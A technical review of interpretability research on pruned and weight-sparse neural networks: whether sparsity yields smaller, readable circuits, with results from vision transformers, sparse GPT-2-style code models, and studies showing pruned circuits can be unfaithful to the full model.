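The most direct way to take advantage of pruning is to draw every connection that remains. In a small experiment posted on the Alignment Forum, the experimenters tried this with a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units and 26,432 weights, and it classified more than 95 percent of test images correctly. After pruning, it had 539 weights and an accuracy of 90.5 percent. The diagram of the remaining computation still had 963 points and 1,173 lines, and the experimenters found it difficult to learn anything from it.

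They then left the first layer unpruned and removed weights only from the later ones. This network kept 95 percent of its weights and was more accurate, at 93.5 percent, yet they found it easier to read. Each unit in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so they could draw its weights as one image of the pattern it detects instead of as 784 lines. Only the later layers, whose weights can't be drawn this way, needed to be sparse. The diagram showed, for instance, that the score for the digit 2 never changed, so the network answered "2" only when every other digit scored lower.

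The experimenters judged readability by eye on a tiny network. Their approach also failed on convolutional networks, because a filter with a single weight still applies that weight across the whole image, which produces many lines. But the digit network is a clear case in which the version with far more weights was easier to understand.

### A control that finetunes without pruning

Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of dense and pruned networks. Its main subject was DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang used Wanda to prune the model to 70 and 90 percent sparsity, then retrained it for two passes through the training images. Some pruned versions learned from the image labels, and others learned to copy the dense model's predictions (distillation). Zhang also gave an unpruned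 copy the same training on labels, a control that most earlier studies lacked.

The comparison covered five levels, from the weights to the input image. The table gives the results for models retrained on labels.

| Level | Measure, and which direction counts as simpler | Dense | Finetuned only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity gap (higher) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
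| Single units | How well a unit separates one class from the rest (higher) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | The same measure (higher) | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not tested |
| Class circuits | Share of the model's nodes (lower) | 15.0% | 0.24 points above dense | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Attribution maps | Advantage over a random order of pixels (higher) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

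In the row for single units, pruning to 70 percent lowered the class-specificity score from 0.853 to 0.791, but finetuning alone lowered it further, to 0.773. Pruning therefore recovered part of the loss from finetuning. Without the finetuned control, pruning would seem to have made units less specific to a class. The benefit was small and did not extend to DeiT-B, an older model, where pruning lowered the score relative to the finetuned control.

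A common test of attribution maps can make a pruned network seem easier to read than it is. The test deletes pixels in the order that the map ranks them and records the model's average confidence. A lower score is better, because a good map makes confidence collapse quickly. The score fell from 0.216 for the dense model to 0.084 after 90 percent pruning, but the pruned model's maps were nearly useless by this test, since deleting pixels in random order gave 0.093. The pruned model had become so fragile that losing any pixels ruined its predictions.

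### Modular weights

Only the weights became simpler than the dense model's on every measure. In a modular network, units form groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them, so a person might hope to study one group at a time. To measure modularity, a program divides the inputs, hidden units and outputs of each multilayer perceptron (one of the two main parts of each transformer block) into 12 groups. It then calculates the share of each group's total connection weight that leads outside the group, and adds up the 12 shares. The sum, called the cut, is low when the groups are nearly separate.

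A sparse network is easier to divide even if its nonzero weights are placed at random. Zhang therefore shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, zeros included, and measured how far the real network's cut was below the average for the shuffled copies. This difference, the modularity gap, doubled at 70 percent sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90 percent.

Most of the added structure comes from which weights are missing. When Zhang left the removed weights at zero and shuffled only the remaining ones among their positions, the modularity gap at 70 percent sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54. Pruning also split off more very small groups. Groups with under 1 percent of a block's nodes made up 20 percent of all groups in the dense model and about 40 percent in the pruned ones, but they never held more than 1.5 percent of the nodes in total.

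### Making circuits comparable

Modular weights would be useful to a reader if they led to simpler decisions. To test this, Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". Each circuit has to reproduce the model's decision on whether an image belongs to that class under mean ablation of all the other nodes. The model has 74,160 nodes, and each has an adjustable score m. The circuit keeps the nodes with positive scores, and training the scores minimises:

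error in reproducing the model's decision + λ Σ σ(mᵢ)

The second term is a smooth count of the nodes in the circuit, and λ sets how heavily each node counts. Each circuit is trained to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, because a circuit trained on the correct labels could do well by following a rule the model does not use.

The size of a circuit also depends on LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a set of activations to a standard spread. Suppose the activations are 3, −3, 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 2.24. LayerNorm divides by this number, so the third value becomes 0.45. If mean ablation sets the first two activations to zero, the standard deviation falls to 0.71 and the third value becomes 1.41. Removing two nodes has roughly tripled the strength of another, so a few nodes may produce an effect that normally takes many. Zhang prevented this with a clamp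 that stops LayerNorm from dividing by less than it does in the full model, which keeps the third value at 0.45 in this example.

Circuits also have to be equally faithful, since a circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to make more mistakes. Simple agreement is a poor guide here. If a model assigns 10 of 100 images to a class, a circuit that never does so agrees with it 90 percent of the time. Zhang used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

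κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A circuit that never chooses the class has a kappa of 0. For each class, Zhang took the lowest kappa that any model's circuit had reached and trimmed the other models' circuits until they only just matched it. These targets averaged 0.69.

### Fewer weights, slightly more nodes

Under these conditions, all four pruned models had slightly larger circuits than the dense model.

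| Model | Average circuit, share of nodes | Difference from dense, in percentage points (95% interval) | Classes with a smaller circuit than dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | | |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 15.6% | +0.57 (0.37 to 0.78) | 30 of 100 |
| 70% pruned, trained on labels | 15.8% | +0.75 (0.50 to 1.00) | 31 of 100 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 15.9% | +0.84 (0.36 to 1.31) | 35 of 100 |
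| 90% pruned, trained on labels | 15.8% | +0.72 (0.23 to 1.19) | 32 of 100 |

The dense model's circuits had about 11,000 nodes each, and pruning added roughly 420 to 620. Finetuning accounts for some of this increase, since finetuning without pruning enlarged circuits by 0.24 points. Magnitude pruning to 70 percent sparsity enlarged them most, by 2.12 points. Pruning also did not make the circuits of different classes more separate. Compared with the dense model, the nodes that appeared in at least 90 percent of a model's circuits made up a similar share of the average circuit at 70 percent sparsity and a slightly larger share at 90 percent.

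The evidence that pruning fails to shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. None of Zhang's alternative settings clearly reduced circuit size, but some removed the increase. When Zhang replaced excluded nodes with their activations on other images instead of their average activations, circuit size did not clearly differ between the 90 percent pruned model and the dense one. Pruned models also lose more accuracy when nodes are replaced with their averages. Doing this to a random tenth of the nodes left the dense model with 76 percent of its accuracy but left the 90 percent pruned models with 2 percent or less, so their circuits may need extra nodes just to keep working during the test.

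The comparison also depends on the clamp. Without it, the distilled models' circuits looked smaller than the dense model's, by 0.18 points at 70 percent sparsity and 2.32 points at 90 percent, but neither difference was statistically clear. The dense circuits had relied more on the extra amplification, so they lost more fidelity without the clamp. A reader who rejects the clamp could call the comparison undecided, but would still have no good evidence that pruning shrinks circuits.

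### Restoring the weights inside a circuit

Comparing circuit sizes means little if the circuits miss what the model's decisions depend on. To check whether they do, Zhang pruned the dense model to 70 percent sparsity in one step, without retraining, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. For one class at a time, Zhang then restored pruned weights that connected two nodes in that class's dense-model circuit and measured how much of the class's lost log-probability returned.

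These weights made up on average 3.6 percent of the weights in the model's blocks, and restoring them undid 93 percent of the damage across all classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between randomly chosen nodes, undid at most 42 percent. Accuracy on the most damaged class, American alligator, had fallen from 92 to 48 percent, and restoring its own circuit's weights brought it back to 92 percent.

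The circuits might contain weights that are important for every class. To check this, Zhang ran a stricter version of the test, comparing weights inside and outside the circuit that came from the same layers and had similar pruning scores. Those inside undid 94 percent of the damage, and those outside undid 8 percent. This shows that the method finds nodes that matter to a particular class. Zhang ran the test only on the dense model's circuits, so it does not establish that the pruned models' circuits are equally complete.

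### Why counting weights gives the opposite answer

Pruning would have looked very successful if Zhang had measured circuits by their number of weights. At 70 percent sparsity, the pruned models' circuits had about a third as many weights as the dense model's, and at 90 percent they had about a ninth as many.

The average class circuit has fewer weights after pruning because the whole network has fewer weights. For every 1,000 weights in the dense model, the circuit contains 228. Pruning 70 percent of the weights leaves 300, and the circuit contains 24.2 percent of those, or about 73. Pruning 90 percent leaves 100, of which the circuit contains about 25. In each case the circuit is roughly a quarter of the network's weights. A random set of nodes would show much the same drop, because pruning removes connections throughout the network, so the drop is not evidence that the decision has become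 simpler.

To understand a decision, a person needs an explanation of each node, and the number of weights per node affects how long each explanation has to be. Pruning leaves the number of nodes about the same and reduces the weights per node, but not by enough to help much. A hidden unit in DeiT-III's multilayer perceptrons has 768 inputs. Wanda removes the same share from every unit, leaving about 230 inputs at 70 percent sparsity and 77 at 90 percent, where the model's accuracy has fallen from 83.7 to about 62 percent. In the rule-extraction experiments, by contrast, pruning could leave a unit with two or three inputs, few enough to list every combination. Until units have that few inputs, the number of nodes is a better measure of how much work the reader has, and 11,000 nodes are far too many to examine by hand.

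Pruning may still simplify the relation between a network's inputs and its output. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, 2026) break down a network's output on one input into the effects of 50 to 150 combinations of words or image patches. In one example, the words "create", "magnetic" and "around" together raise a language model's confidence that the next word is "conductors". When they pruned two image classifiers step by step, combinations of four or more patches disappeared first, and accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell once pruning began to remove combinations of one to three patches.

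About half of the complex combinations raised the score of the correct class and half lowered it, so they largely cancelled out. Light pruning therefore seems to remove complexity that contributed little, which is broadly consistent with Frankle and Bau's first hypothesis. But pruning also creates new combinations, so the full list is not necessarily shorter. The list also shows only which parts of an input affect the answer, and doesn't explain what any hidden unit does.

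Zhang suggests that the timing of sparsity explains why pruned circuits do not shrink. Dense training spreads each decision over many nodes, and pruning then removes connections without reorganising the computation. A network that has few weights throughout training may have to organise its computation around them. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that circuits in their weight-sparse language models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models. However, Gao and colleagues studied small language models on simple tasks, and Zhang did not run the direct test, which would be to train a vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch.

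## Does training with few weights from the start give readable circuits?

Zhang pruned vision transformers after training, whereas Gao and colleagues limited the number of nonzero weights in their language models during training.

Their models have nearly the same design as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. Every layer reads from the channels and adds its results back to them. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while multilayer perceptrons work on one token at a time. Each unit in the sparse models reads only a few channels, rather than all of them as in a dense model.

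Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels. They were trained on Python code that two OpenAI models had generated. About 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Training repeats three steps:

1. Calculate an ordinary update for every weight, including those that are currently zero.
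2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. Lower that fraction slightly, until it reaches its target halfway through training.

The models start out dense, lose nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training, and spend the second half at full sparsity. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues extended the gradual reduction to 80 percent of training. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if a single update makes it large enough to replace one of the remaining nonzero weights, whereas ordinary pruning usually removes a weight permanently.

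The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, has to rise as the number of nonzero weights (L0) falls. Gao and colleagues made it proportional to 1/√L0, so a model with a quarter as many nonzero weights has twice the learning rate. Without this adjustment, gradually tightening the limit on nonzero weights brought no benefit.

In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of activations at each type of node and set the others to zero. They left one part of the model dense, a table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. The table has about 4 million entries, but a person can understand all of them in the same way, and with the table in place the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

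### Searching for the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, it must close a string with either a single or a double quote. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different commands to add to each.

To find a circuit, they attach an adjustable number to every node. A node with a positive number stays, and mean ablation replaces the others on every token of every example. With the model's own weights frozen, training adjusts these numbers to minimise:

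error on the task + c × number of nodes kept

The constant c sets the penalty for keeping a node. Because each node is either kept or removed, training uses the slope of a sigmoid in place of the missing gradient, as some methods for binary units do. A final search finds just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent (e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86).

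The size of a circuit depends on both the model and the effort put into this search. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task, adjusting the settings as they went, and the first results were generally poor. Their method still found much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest estimated influence on the answer.

The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on the training data as a whole. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, whatever target the researchers set for the task loss. When they ablated a task's circuit and left the rest of the sparse model intact, the model's performance on that task collapsed.

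Counting edges favours a sparse model, as it did with Zhang's pruned transformers, but a replication that counted nodes instead still found smaller circuits for the sparse models in most comparisons. In that replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained one dense and three sparse models on simple stories. On two tasks that involved matching a pronoun to a name, all three sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes than the dense model's at the same task loss. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin.

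The sparse models used fewer nodes than the dense model, even though they had 1,024 to 4,096 channels and the dense model had 128. This is a rough check because Drori's models had only two layers and unequal numbers of nonzero weights. Drori also questions whether the circuits match what the unpruned models do.

The size of the gap may also depend on how researchers look for circuits in dense models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons in a language model's multilayer perceptrons are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Dense models may therefore contain smaller circuits than earlier work suggested.

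### Closing a string

Small circuits are useful only if people can understand them, so Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and worked through them by hand. The first selects the closing quote for a Python string, which must match the opening quote.

The circuit depends on an attention head. For each token, a head calculates a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far, gives the most attention to the tokens with the largest products, and copies a weighted average of their values. In this circuit, the steps are:

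1. At the opening quote, two units in the first multilayer perceptron become active. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first unit as its key and the second as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is positive whatever the text says. The head therefore attends to the opening quote, ignores the words in between, and copies the type of quote.
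4. A positive result favours a closing double quote, and a negative result favours a single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes these connections as sufficient and necessary for the task.

The explanation is slightly less exact on other text. Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant across the training data, which should make no difference if the query is constant. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, about 18 percent of the increase when they set the head's output to zero. They also found that only some of the circuit's nodes had exactly one meaning across all the training data.

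### Counting brackets

The second circuit, mentioned earlier, tracks how deeply a list is nested. A flat list needs one closing bracket at the end of a row, and a list inside another list needs two.

The model first marks every open bracket. An attention head in layer 2 then averages these marks over all the text so far. The head's query is almost zero, so its products with the keys are almost equal and the head attends to all tokens almost equally. The head writes the average to a single channel, where a larger value means deeper nesting.

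A head in layer 4 turns this depth into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens for attention. If one token's score is 3 below the sink, the head gives that token about 5 percent of its attention, compared with about 95 percent if the score is 3 above. A modest difference in depth can therefore switch the head from nearly off to nearly on, and when it is on, the model closes two brackets.

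The explanation predicts a second mistake besides the failure on long lists. To illustrate both with made-up numbers, suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the head switches on when the average exceeds 0.15.

| Text so far | Average | Model closes | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 1 open bracket in 10 tokens | 0.10 | one bracket | yes |
| Nested list, 2 open brackets in 10 tokens | 0.20 | two brackets | yes |
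| Longer nested list, 2 open brackets in 20 tokens | 0.10 | one bracket | no |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket, 2 in 10 tokens | 0.20 | two brackets | no |

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in practice. On long nested lists, the unpruned model's errors followed the fading of the depth channel. Unmatched brackets in a comment also made the model close two brackets on a flat list. Dense models of similar ability made mistakes on long lists too, which suggests they may count brackets in a similar way.

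These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, since a mistaken explanation would be unlikely to yield correct ones. But the simplified circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, omits a good deal. For example, layer 3 strengthens the depth signal, and Gao and colleagues removed that step and rescaled the output of layer 2 to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition, and they checked for this by replacing the layer 3 signal with a multiple of the layer 2 signal. This raised the training loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the layer 3 signal, so most of what layer 3 added to that channel repeated the layer 2 signal.

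### Reading a model without choosing a task

Each of these explanations began with a task and a set of examples. Gao and colleagues hope that people can eventually read a sparse model directly, by working out what its nodes mean and following their edges. To judge how close they were to this goal, they counted every edge between a circuit's main components and the rest of the model, including edges the task does not need.

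| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the model | Could someone trace it without task examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 units and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | probably |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation | probably not |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | perhaps not |

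The third circuit works in two steps. When the code creates a variable called "current" as a set, one head copies the variable's name into the token for the set. When the name appears again, another head attends to the token carrying that name and copies the type from it. Gao and colleagues consider this explanation partial.

Circuits for the harder tasks are difficult to read because concepts are still spread over several nodes that also take part in other tasks, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may help the model, or that much wider models might work without it.

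### Can a single weight have an explanation?

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, uses no tasks. It examines whether a short rule can state when a single weight matters across the kind of text the model was trained on.

For each weight, they set it to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as small Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule is true, and calculate:

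recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If keeping the weight only where the rule is true gives a loss of 2.001, the recovery is 0.9, so the rule accounts for most of what the weight does. The second test keeps the weight only where the rule is false. A loss of 2.009 in this test would give a recovery of 0.1, which would mean the weight does little elsewhere. To pass, a rule needs a recovery of at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second. It also has to be false for at least half of all tokens, which excludes rules that are true almost everywhere.

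The best rule for a weight could fit the original text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested it once on new text and then on ten more samples. Its average score on those ten samples had to be reliably high.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On one new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
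| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the multilayer perceptrons. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a machine-learning conference abstract, reports the more generous results from one new sample, 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. The stricter test lowers all the figures but widens the proportional gap between sparse and dense models.

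Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because both learned from the same stories. Reliable rules were about six times as common in the sparse one. The other two models differ in their training text as well as their sparsity, and a rule about nearby tokens may suit Python better than general prose.

Part of the difference may come from the size of each weight's effect. Removing a single weight from a dense model usually changes so little that there is hardly anything to explain. The sparse models had many more weights with a large effect, and about a quarter of those had a reliable rule. Sparse training therefore seems to concentrate the computation in fewer, more important weights, whose effects are large enough to describe.

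Rules for single weights can also show how a unit works, which a label such as "detects digits" does not. One unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights showed that some matter for one-digit numbers, some for two-digit numbers and some for three-digit numbers.

Even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some may have a simple role that the method cannot express, because nearly all of its rules use only the current token and its neighbours. For example, the method would probably find no reliable rule for a weight that matters only inside an open string. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the share that passed by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models did not change. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters,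 not what it contributes.

### What a smaller circuit costs

Gao and colleagues tried several ways to make circuits smaller without making the model worse. They measured the model's ability by its loss on its training data.

| Change | Ability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | worse | smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | better | smaller |
| Longer training | better | generally larger |

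Only the second change improves both, because it adds places where a nonzero weight could go. A matrix with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 10,000 nonzero weights has an average of 10 connections per output. If both dimensions double and the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the average falls to 5. The larger matrix can still represent anything the smaller one could, since its extra rows and columns can be all zeros, and it also allows more wiring patterns.

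Limiting the number of active units (activation sparsity) improved the balance between ability and circuit size when the limit was mild, but models with too much activation sparsity did worse on both than other models. Weight sparsity and activation sparsity can partly substitute for each other, because models with sparser weights could have more active units at once before their features became polysemantic.

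Adding zeros can improve a model, but it takes extra computation because computers mostly cannot skip them. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights do not form. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, compared with about 60 trillion in its other processing units. Training is even harder to speed up because the method calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros, so that a zero weight can become nonzero again. Many units also stop responding to any input during training, which wastes part of the model.

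These problems are most of the reason the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to reduce the gap, but they argue that even custom chips could not close it, because they would have to route each weight separately. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train new models a downside of the method. The benefit is that researchers can be certain most features are not connected to each other at all, so they don't have to rule out many weak connections.

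### Larger models and harder tasks

Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still called this a challenge. Explaining more complex behaviour is a separate problem. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao and colleagues' forum announcement, asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which must involve far more than two units and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous at this level of detail, so people would probably need software to interpret them. They also think capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

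In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) applied the same kind of sparse training to short logical proofs. Their models had as many layers and channels as most of Gao and colleagues' models, and between 0 and 90 percent of each model's 415.7 million weights were zero. The models learned to predict the next step in proofs that used one rule or combined several. At 75 percent sparsity, they remained accurate on the basic training data but did worse when the training data varied more in format.

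Sheng and Fu's circuits for combined proofs contained nodes that were missing from the circuits for the separate rules. Removing these nodes from a sparse model lowered its accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on its accuracy on single rules. This suggests that the nodes help to combine the rules, which is a more abstract role than detecting a quote or a bracket. However, the methods Sheng and Fu used to extract and compare circuits strongly affected whether two models seemed to share one. Their models were also far less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, so the results do not show that very sparse models stay readable on such tasks.

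### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Because sparse models take so much compute, OpenAI sees more promise in extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train readable models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" between them. Before each layer, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back.

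Training rewards accurate conversion in both directions. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model, cross a single bridge and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions. This is meant to make the two models do similar work at each layer.

Gao and colleagues then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. They found a sparse channel that represented the type of quote, changed its value from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit had a weaker effect, making the dense model more likely to predict a colon at the end of a line of code. The edits suggest that the two models store some of the same information in corresponding places, although the dense model could still use that information through a different and more complicated circuit.

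### Making a dense model sparse afterwards

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to add sparsity to a finished model without training a second one. They left the weights dense and reduced the number of links between tokens. They gave each possible link an on-off gate and trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss close to the original. In OLMo-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, 0.44 percent of the links remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

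Circuits in the retrained models had up to 100 times fewer edges. These edges connect whole attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, so the figure is not comparable with Gao and colleagues' sixteenfold reduction. Draye and colleagues' method makes it easier to see where information travels, but it doesn't explain what the dense weights inside each component do with that information.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, made the weights themselves easier to trace. They replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

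W ≈ AB

This creates a new set of units between A and B. Each one reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For instance, a unit that reads three inputs and writes to three outputs uses six nonzero weights in place of nine entries in W. Enough of these units can approximate a dense matrix, even though each has few connections.

To choose A and B, Yan and colleagues run a small amount of text through the model and minimise the difference between the outputs of W and AB, while limiting the number of nonzero weights. They improve A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and repeat. The result depends on sparsity, since the circuits needed more edges when Yan and colleagues split a matrix into two dense factors that reproduced it exactly.

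They tested the method on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion weights, and on all 48 attention and multilayer-perceptron matrices of GPT-2 Small at once. They compared this full replacement with a model of the same design that they trained from scratch with sparse weights.

| Method | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition only | 4.19 million | 26.77 million | 3.90 |
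| Decomposition, then further training of the nonzero weights | 20.6 million | 26.77 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2.884 billion | 26.77 million | 3.45 |

With further training, the decomposed model matched the sparse one using less than 1 percent as many tokens. That figure excludes the tokens used to train GPT-2 originally, which is reasonable when the goal is to understand a model that already exists. On two of four tasks, the two methods needed circuits of broadly similar size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the sparse-trained model barely affected performance or improved it, so the search had not found the parts the model relied on for those tasks. The decomposed model's circuits passed this removal test on all four tasks.

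The comparison does not cover the very sparse models in which Gao and colleagues found their clearest circuits. About 68 percent of the weights in the comparison were zero, while Gao and colleagues' models had up to 99.9 percent, and Yan and colleagues did not limit activations in their sparse-trained model. Decomposition might work less well at higher sparsity, because fewer nonzero weights would have to reproduce the same dense matrices.

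There is also less evidence that people can interpret the new units. Yan and colleagues examined six of them in a circuit for comparing numbers and linked four to numbers, quantities or measurements. They based each label on the unit's 20 strongest responses in a sample of 2,048 tokens, which is too little text to rule out other meanings.

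## Do small circuits describe what the network does?

A small circuit is useful only if it shows how the full model performs the task. Gao and colleagues found their circuits by searching for a few nodes that could do a task with every other node frozen. Any set of nodes that works meets this criterion, so the search can produce a mechanism that the full model never uses.

Suppose two nodes influence the choice between "she" and "he". When a female name appears, one node adds 2 to the score for "she" and the other subtracts 2, so they cancel out and the full model chooses the pronoun some other way. If pruning keeps the first node and removes the second, that node alone now picks "she" correctly. This circuit is small, accurate and easy to describe, but it is not how the full model chooses a pronoun.

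The search also has about 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 30 nodes to choose from, even in a model with only 1,000 nodes. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori's replication of Gao and colleagues' work, cites earlier studies in which networks with random weights did well on image tasks once researchers had masked the right parts. One commenter objected that a big enough heap of scrap metal will contain something that works as a screw, but real screws are still informative. The objection is fair, since success on random networks does not prove that circuits in trained networks are accidents. Testing whether they are requires comparing a circuit with the model it came from.

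### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori made that comparison with the story models described earlier. The sparse versions usually had smaller circuits, which also looked easy to interpret. In one task, the model has to continue a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". About 10 nodes were enough to do this well.

Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, requiring "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No ordinary story continues "when rita went to the woods," with another "when", so there is no reason to expect the full model to contain a mechanism for this. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 percent for the required word.

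The circuit for the invented behaviour was three times as large as the one for the real behaviour, so size is some evidence of whether the model performs a task. But at 30 nodes it was still very small, and its low loss did not indicate that the behaviour was invented.

### Missing attention and changed nodes

The circuit for the ordinary pronoun task works differently from the full model. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name. The circuit keeps nodes from that head but none of its queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gets the right answer because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the whole prompt contains little except the name. Drori notes that this shortcut was not available to the full model. Someone who studied only the circuit would miss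 that the head has to attend to the name in the full model.

Some nodes also changed what they responded to, since removing some of a node's inputs can change which text activates it. Drori gives three examples, two from a task with two names and one from a task about punctuation.

| Task | The node's activation in the circuit | The same node in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
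| The same task | Positive on the last token only if the first name is female | Does not depend on the first name at the last token |
| Choosing a full stop or a question mark | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not show whether the sentence is a question |

The first change is fairly mild, because the node distinguishes male from female names in both the circuit and the full model. The other two undermine the explanation of the circuit. In the second example, the node lowers the score for "him" in the circuit when the first name is female. It cannot do this in the full model, because its activation at that point is unrelated to the first name. A researcher can catch this kind of error by recording each node's activations in both the circuit and the full model.

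### Circuits that follow the wrong rule

In the task with two names, Drori pruned the models using only prompts in which the names had different genders. Two rules give the right answer on all such prompts, but they give different answers when the names have the same gender.

| Prompt | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him (right) | him (right) |
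| "when leo went to the shop, samuel urged" | him (right) | her (wrong) |

The full model had 3,072 channels. Counting only "him" and "her", it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89 percent on different-gender prompts and 81 percent on same-gender ones. Drori pruned it 100 times, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. In 77 of the runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15.

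Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. Random guessing would give about 50 percent, so these circuits were following the second rule. The full model cannot have relied on that rule alone, or it would have failed on the same prompts.

The settings were the same in every run, so which rule a circuit followed depended on chance. A researcher who pruned the model only once would have found one readable circuit and had no sign that another run could give a different explanation. Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would remove this particular ambiguity, but Drori knew the two candidate rules in advance. Researchers studying an unfamiliar behaviour may not know which prompts to add.

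### The LayerNorm loophole

LayerNorm is another reason the search can succeed without finding the model's real mechanism. Drori found that it amplifies the remaining nodes in pruned language models. The activations entering the final LayerNorm were smaller in a pruned model than in the full one, so LayerNorm enlarged them more. Zhang's clamp prevented this effect in vision transformers.
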